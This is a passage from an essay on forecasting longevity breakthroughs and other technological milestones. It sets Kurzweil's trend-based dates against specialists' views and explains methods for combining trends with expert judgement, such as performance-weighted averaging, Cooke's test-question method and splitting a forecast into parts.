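Steven Austad, a biologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, thinks someone already alive in 2000 will live to 150. That year he and Olshansky bet on it, each putting $150 into an investment fund that will go to the winner's heirs in 2150. For Austad to win, the person must also still have a sound mind. The two men expected the fund to grow to about $500 million, which optimistically extrapolates a return of 10 percent a year over 150 years. In 2016 they doubled their stakes.

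Austad accepts Olshansky's figures but says they don't affect the bet. Both agreed from the start that nobody would reach 150 without a breakthrough in treating ageing itself, probably by the middle of this century. They disagree about whether that breakthrough will come. Austad says of Olshansky, "But then he is a demographer", and adds, "I am a biologist, and biology is where the real action is."

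Animal experiments give him some grounds for hope. In 2009, researchers reported that the drug rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice by roughly a tenth even when they began taking it in late middle age. De Grey complains that Olshansky's paper calls such breakthroughs implausible in its title without giving a reason. This is a fair criticism of the title, since data on past death rates can't show whether someone will invent a new kind of treatment. The paper itself says that the limits it describes "are not brick walls".

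The optimists also have a historical precedent. In the 1960s many experts thought death rates could hardly fall further because medicine had nearly conquered infectious disease, according to *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*. Better prevention and treatment of heart disease then lowered death rates substantially. People have also lived past several limits that earlier researchers proposed with good arguments.

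In a more recent example, the weight-loss drug semaglutide reduced deaths from all causes by 19 percent in a trial of 17,600 people who had heart disease and were overweight. By the eight-year rule, that is equivalent to nearly two and a half years of ageing. This is a remarkable result for one drug, but patients get the benefit only once. To sustain escape velocity, medicine would need another advance of that size, for the whole population, every two and a half years.

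Even if Austad wins, Kurzweil could be wrong by decades. Someone born in 2000 will be 32 in 2032, Kurzweil's date, and could still live to 150 if the treatment she needs arrives fifty years later.

### What to look for by 2032

| Evidence | Would favour Kurzweil | Would favour the specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Death rates after 65 in rich countries | falling by about 8 percent a year | falling by 1 or 2 percent a year |
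| Trials of treatments for ageing | a large fall in deaths from several diseases at once | small effects, or benefits for one disease |
| Simulated trials | regulators accept them as the main proof that new drugs work | regulators still require trials in people |
| AI-designed drugs in Phase II | success well above 40 percent | success near the usual rate |

American life expectancy rose by 1.1 years in 2022 and 0.9 in 2023, mostly because of recovery from the pandemic. Such gains can be mistaken for escape velocity, so a fair test should compare death rates with those of 2019 and require them to keep falling for several years.

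Kurzweil's forecast also covers only "the most diligent and informed people", who may be too few to affect national statistics. Diligent people tend to be richer and healthier to begin with, so comparing them with everyone else would prove little. To test the forecast, researchers would have to choose a group in advance and see whether its own death rates fall fast enough from year to year.

Tests of "biological age" would be a poor substitute. Kurzweil told Hamilton that such tests had put his age at 38 when he was 40, and at 40 about sixteen years later. By that measure, he was already getting back more than ten months a year in 2005, two and a half times what he now says is possible.

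If none of the evidence in the table favours Kurzweil by 2032, his date will have been wrong, but that won't prove Olshansky right about the rest of the century. Kurzweil's forecast can also be checked in 2029. If the gain for diligent people is to grow by a constant percentage each year, from four months a year in 2025 to twelve in 2032, it should be between seven and eight months by then.

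## How to combine a trend with expert opinion

Someone planning a pension fund or a research budget needs one forecast, with a range, that uses what Kurzweil and Olshansky each know rather than siding with either. She could average their dates, giving more weight to the method with the better record, or use the trend for some parts of the forecast and the experts for others. She could also ask the experts about something they judge better than dates.

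### Averaging by past accuracy

In 1969 J. M. Bates and Clive Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using each set's past errors to decide how much weight to give it. Their paper, reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010), reports that the combined forecasts can have a lower mean squared error than either original set.

The same method works for a trend and a panel of experts. Let a be the typical error (standard deviation) of dates from the trend, b the typical error of the experts' dates, and r the correlation between the two errors. If the trend gets a weight of w and the experts get 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

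w²a² + (1 − w)²b² + 2w(1 − w)rab.

If neither source is biased, the best weight on the trend is the one that makes this variance smallest:

w = (b² − rab)/(a² + b² − 2rab).

Suppose that in 2010 a trend pointed to 2030 for some milestone, with a typical error of 8 years, while experts expected it in 2050, with a typical error of 16. If r is 0.3, then

w = (256 − 38.4)/(64 + 256 − 76.8) ≈ 0.89,

and the combined date is about 2032. If the two errors were equal, each source would get half the weight and the date would be 2040.

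In this example, adding the expert forecast reduces the typical error only slightly, from 8 years for the trend alone to 7.8. If the experts' errors were uncorrelated with the trend's (r = 0), the typical error would fall to 7.2 years. At r = 0.6, the best weight on the trend is 1.08, so the experts get a negative weight and the combined date is 2028, earlier than either forecast. The algebra is correct, but a forecaster would have to know r very well to trust the result.

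For quarterly inflation, she can calculate a, b and r from decades of past errors. A milestone happens only once, so she has to use errors from other milestones that seem similar, and there are usually only a few. Suppose she finds five past expert forecasts and five trend forecasts, and the experts' errors were typically twice as large as the trend's. With so few cases, the true ratio could be about three times as large or a third as large. The right weight on the trend could then be anywhere from 25% to 100%.

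She also has to decide how to measure an error. In the example, the trend gave a wait of 20 years and the experts gave 40, so both typical errors were 40 percent of the wait. The trend was twice as accurate in years, but the two sources were equally accurate in percentage terms. If she applies the formula to the logarithms of the waits, each source gets half the weight. The combined wait is then √(20 × 40) ≈ 28 years, and the date is 2038 instead of 2032. Measuring errors in years tends to favour the earlier forecast, which in these disputes is usually Kurzweil's.

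Averaging can't remove an error that both sources share. If the trend and the experts are both ten years late, every weighted average of them is too. The trend models and the experts shared an error of this kind on energy costs.

*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, adjusting the average for the predictable part of its error. For the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which covers the main economic indices, an adjustment with a coefficient of around 0.5 often made the average materially more accurate. But economists forecast the same quantities repeatedly and soon learn how far off they were, which gives them a series of errors that nobody has for a single milestone.

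### Why simple averages are hard to beat

Since the best weights are uncertain, a forecaster might give the trend and expert opinion equal weight. Equal weighting works surprisingly well in other fields. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than fifty years of research and found wide agreement that simple averages are hard to beat. In an early forecasting competition with 1,001 data series, the simple average outperformed the individual models. In M4, a more recent competition, an equal-weight combination came third for yearly data, ahead of many far more elaborate methods.

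Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, because weights that reflect past accuracy should do better. Part of the answer is that those weights have to be estimated, which introduces error. *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination* explains that equal weights avoid this error but ignore differences in past accuracy. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two sets of weights must differ a great deal before the combined forecasts differ meaningfully.

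Equal weights limit the error if the forecaster misjudges which source is more accurate. In the example, if the trend's typical error is 8 years and the experts' is 16, as she estimated, equal weights raise the combined error from 7.8 years to 10. If the two errors are the other way round, giving the trend 89 percent of the weight produces a typical error of 14.6 years, while equal weights still produce 10. She could also move her estimated weights part of the way towards equality. Moving them halfway gives the trend 70 percent of the weight and changes the date to 2036.

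Most of this evidence comes from quantities that people forecast repeatedly, such as economic growth and unemployment. It supports starting with equal weights for milestones, but nobody has shown that they work as well there.

Wang and colleagues also warn that averaging helps little when the forecasts rest on the same information. Combining a trend with expert opinion is less prone to this problem, because the trend is based on past measurements and the experts know about the remaining obstacles. This advantage shrinks once the experts have seen the trend. An AI researcher who bases her date on METR's time horizons is partly repeating the trend, so averaging her forecast with it would count the trend twice.

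### Weighting experts by test questions

Experts on the same panel can differ greatly in how well they forecast. According to the magazine Resources, some experts who say they are 90 percent certain that a value lies in a range are right less than 10 percent of the time, while others can be taken at their word. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method in the 1980s for telling them apart:

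1. An analyst chooses test questions from the experts' own field, often ten or more, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.
2. For each test question and each real one, every expert gives a median and a 5th and 95th percentile.
3. The analyst scores the experts on statistical accuracy, which is Cooke's term for calibration, and on informativeness, meaning how narrow the ranges are.
4. The product of the two scores determines each expert's weight, and the analyst uses the weights to average the experts' probabilities.

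An expert therefore can't earn a high weight by giving very wide ranges, or by giving narrow ones that miss.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 studies that had used the method since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 test questions. About three quarters of the experts were so inaccurate that bad luck could not plausibly explain it. To test performance weighting fairly, Cooke and his co-authors used 80 percent of each study's questions to set the weights and the rest to score the weighted forecasts. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies because they gave narrower ranges, although their statistical accuracy was slightly lower.

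They also tested whether luck explained the differences between experts by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. If it did, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy score was higher than that of at least 95 percent of its shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce that result in two or three studies.

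How an analyst combines the answers also matters. Suppose one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities keeps weight on both experts' ranges. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined probabilities was close to 200.

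Across the 49 studies, averaging the medians typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining the probabilities with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, attributes this to a few single-number forecasts that are so far off that the average may never converge. Adding more experts makes that average worse, but larger and more diverse panels do help when experts give probabilities.

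The same choice arises with the dates 2030 and 2050. If both errors follow a bell curve, averaging the two 5th percentiles and the two 95th percentiles gives a range of 2020 to 2060. Averaging the probabilities with equal weights gives a range of 2019 to 2071, with a median of 2037. The wider range is better because it includes the late dates that the experts consider quite possible.

But Cooke's weights can be unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 test questions, and Cooke and colleagues recalculated the experts' weights using every possible set of 13 of those questions. Eight experts received some weight from at least one set, and seven of them ranged from none of the weight to all of it, depending on the set. The evidence supports the method in general, but not the weights for any particular panel.

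Test questions are also less useful for judging long forecasts, because the analyst needs the answers soon. A biologist who gives excellent ranges for next year's trial results may have no skill at predicting what medicine will achieve by 2045. Her score is still better evidence than her reputation. The analyst can also use a trend model to answer the same questions and score its forecasts on the same scale as the experts'.

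### Dividing the work

The trend and the experts may each help with a different part of the forecast, which averaging their answers ignores. The trend can show when a metric will reach a given level. Experts can judge what level the milestone needs and what else is missing, and the forecaster then adds the resulting delays. This fits what Fye and her colleagues found in old technology forecasts, where quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen and experts were best at predicting whether it would.

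Kurzweil's date for human-level AI already has this structure, except that he judged the extra delay for software himself.

Kurzweil thinks simulations will replace most drug trials in people. Suppose a panel of biologists gives a 60 percent chance that simulating a patient well enough will require computing a hundred times cheaper than in 2026, and a 40 percent chance that it will require computing ten thousand times cheaper. These probabilities are invented for illustration. Computing per dollar has doubled about every eighteen months over the long run. If that trend continues, computing will be a hundred times cheaper in about 10 years and ten thousand times cheaper in about 20.

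The biologists also expect that researchers will then have to build the simulator, check it against real patients and convince regulators. They give a 50 percent chance that this takes 5 years and a 30 percent chance that it takes 15. The remaining 20 percent is for the possibility that scientists won't understand the body well enough this century. If the two judgements are independent, the forecaster can multiply the probabilities:

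| Fall in the cost of computing | Further work | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold (10 years) | 5 years | 2041 | 30% |
| 100-fold (10 years) | 15 years | 2051 | 18% |
| 10,000-fold (20 years) | 5 years | 2051 | 20% |
| 10,000-fold (20 years) | 15 years | 2061 | 12% |
| either | not finished this century | none | 20% |

The chance of success is 30 percent by 2041, 68 percent by 2051 and 80 percent by 2061, so the median date is 2051. A forecaster who used only the curve and the more likely requirement would have predicted 2036.

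Adding the delays assumes that the further work can't start until computing is cheap enough. If researchers can do that work while computing gets cheaper, only the longer delay matters, and the median moves to 2046.

The two judgements may also be linked, since a body that is harder to simulate probably needs both more computing and more research. Suppose the further work can take as little as five years only if a hundredfold fall in cost is enough. The biologists' separate probabilities stay the same, but the chance of success by 2041 rises from 30 to 50 percent. The forecaster should therefore ask how long the further work would take if a hundredfold fall is enough, and how long if it is not.

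The dates in the table also need error bands, because the trend itself is uncertain, and the forecast should leave some probability for routes that nobody on the panel has thought of. AlphaFold, for example, predicted protein structures without explaining how proteins fold, which a panel might have listed as a requirement.

Dividing the work shows where people disagree. Kurzweil and a sceptical biologist might both accept the trend in computing, then find that their dates differ only because one allows five years for what follows and the other fifteen. It also produces forecasts they can check early. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, an approach developed with the forecasting site Metaculus, breaks a scenario into the factors that drive it and then into questions that will have definite answers. For simulated trials, one question might be whether a regulator will accept a simulation as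 the main evidence for any drug by 2030. If the answer surprises the forecasters, they revise the breakdown.

### Asking experts what they can judge

Someone who understands a technology may know much less about the laws, prices and habits that affect its adoption. In 2021 Tamara Savage and three colleagues proposed combining technical experts' judgements with those of people who study public policy and technology adoption, over several rounds. In their pilot study, forecasters who received briefings on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help. Experts' ranges are usually too narrow, so this is probably an improvement, but wider ranges don't show that the forecasters knew more.

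Direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, is too new to have a useful cost trend. In *Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture*, Sievert, Schmidt and Steffen (2024) asked experts to rate how complex each component is to design and how much engineers must customise it, rather than to forecast costs. The researchers then assigned each component a range of learning rates (the percentage falls in Wright's law) from mature technologies with similar characteristics. For one design, they projected a cost of $341 per tonne of carbon dioxide once the industry's cumulative capacity reaches a billion tonnes a year, with a 90 percent range from $226 to $544.

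*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* tested the method on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, whose costs were already known. It reports that the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. This is encouraging, but a wide range overlaps with actual costs more easily than a narrow one. The classification that links ratings to learning rates also dates from 2020, when its creators already knew how much cheaper solar and wind power had become. Forecasting a technology whose costs are still unknown would be a harder test.

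In 2024, the International Energy Agency drew on experts' cost forecasts to project that geothermal costs could fall by up to 80 percent by 2035. For the 2026 geothermal study, researchers instead asked eleven experts to rate the complexity and customisation of two new designs, one that fractures hot rock and one that circulates fluid through sealed wells. On a scale from 1 to 3, the experts rated the designs' complexity at 2.5 and 2.4, compared with 2.0 for existing plants. They thought the new designs needed only slightly less customisation than existing plants. The cost of existing plants has risen by about 20 percent with each doubling of worldwide capacity, so the researchers doubt that the new designs will become cheaper as quickly as solar panels did.

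A similar questionnaire on ageing might ask biologists how many separate processes a treatment has to change, how often similar results in mice have carried over to people, and whether each patient would need a different treatment. Biologists get feedback on questions like these, which is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition. The questionnaire wouldn't ask when medicine will reach longevity escape velocity, so the forecaster would still have to turn the answers into a date, with no past successes against ageing from which to estimate the equivalent of a learning rate.

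The choice of experts also matters. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of methods for forecasting health technologies, cites an analysis of large technology surveys in Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998. Experts who rated themselves as most knowledgeable tended to be more optimistic than those who rated themselves somewhat lower, whereas Kurzweil's idea of scientist's pessimism implies the opposite. A panel should therefore include people from neighbouring fields, and the analyst should check whether the dates they predict differ from the specialists'.

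### When to shift the weight

A forecaster who can't estimate a and b can start with equal weights and adjust them according to six conditions:

| Condition | More weight on the trend | More weight on the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Length and stability of the data | many doublings at a steady rate | few doublings, or an erratic rate |
| Distance beyond the data | the horizon is much shorter than the record | the horizon is longer than the record |
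| Link between metric and milestone | close, as with chess ratings and the championship | loose, as with sequencing costs and new drugs |
| Physical limits | none within reach | the trend would soon run into a known limit |
| Experts' scored record | poor, or nobody has scored it | good on similar questions |
| Wording of the question | the experts' dates change with the wording | their dates stay about the same |

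The usual advice for Wright's law is to have data covering at least three doublings of capacity, but many forecasts of geothermal costs rely on a dataset covering only 0.3 doublings.

Even a long record may give no clear rate. *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* (Gambhir, Green and colleagues, 2021) reproduces estimates for solar power from 13 studies, with learning rates from 10 to 47 percent depending on the data and period. After five more doublings, the cost would be 59 percent of today's at the lowest rate and 4 percent at the highest.

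Experts who expect a physical limit to stop a trend should be able to explain what causes that limit. Engineers could do this for chip clock speeds. A predicted limit with a known physical cause deserves much more weight than an assumed "floor" like those in the models of solar costs.

The analyst can easily test the effect of wording by asking half the panel the question in one form and half in another. AI researchers' dates differed by 69 years depending on whether the question asked about "tasks" or "occupations". That gap is a good reason to give their median date less weight, but not to ignore what they said about particular obstacles.

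Sometimes both sources do poorly on these conditions, as when a short trend is only loosely related to the milestone and the experts' past forecasts have never been scored. In that case, shifting weight from one to the other doesn't help, and the forecaster should widen the range instead.

A trend that deserves heavy weight may also support the scientists' view. Death rates have a long record and are closely linked to longevity escape velocity, and extrapolating them gives a date far later than Kurzweil's 2032.

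### Breakthroughs without a reference class

All these methods rely on past cases, and a sceptic can object that a real breakthrough has no precedent. To calculate how wrong a forecast is likely to be, a statistician needs a reference class, or a set of similar cases. The first machine with human abilities and the first cure for ageing don't belong to any such set. Someone who compares human-level AI with chess will expect it much sooner than someone who compares it with fusion power, and no formula can show which comparison is right.

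Bistline (2015) argues in *Energy Technology Expert Elicitations* that analysts can't rely on past trends or similar technologies to forecast new ones accurately. Gambhir and colleagues report that several researchers therefore recommend asking experts, since progress may come from "unique breakthroughs".

The objection is a good reason to distrust an exact weight such as 0.89, but it applies to the experts too. No biologist has experience of defeating ageing, so one who says it will take "fifty years" is also relying on an unstated comparison, perhaps with the history of cancer research. A planner can't avoid the problem by refusing to choose a weight, because using only the experts' date gives the trend a weight of zero.

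Forecasts of breakthroughs can form a reference class even if the breakthroughs don't. Coulom's forecast of ten years for Go was five times the actual wait, while Simon and Newell's forecast of ten years for chess was a quarter of it. A complete record of such forecasts would show how far the actual wait usually differs from the predicted one.

Suppose the actual wait were often a fifth as long as the forecast, or five times as long. Such forecasts would be far too imprecise for Kurzweil's original purpose of timing his inventions, but they would still be useful to the panel that discussed self-replicating machines. A forecast of a hundred years would leave a real chance that the machines would arrive within twenty, too soon to dismiss the safety worries.
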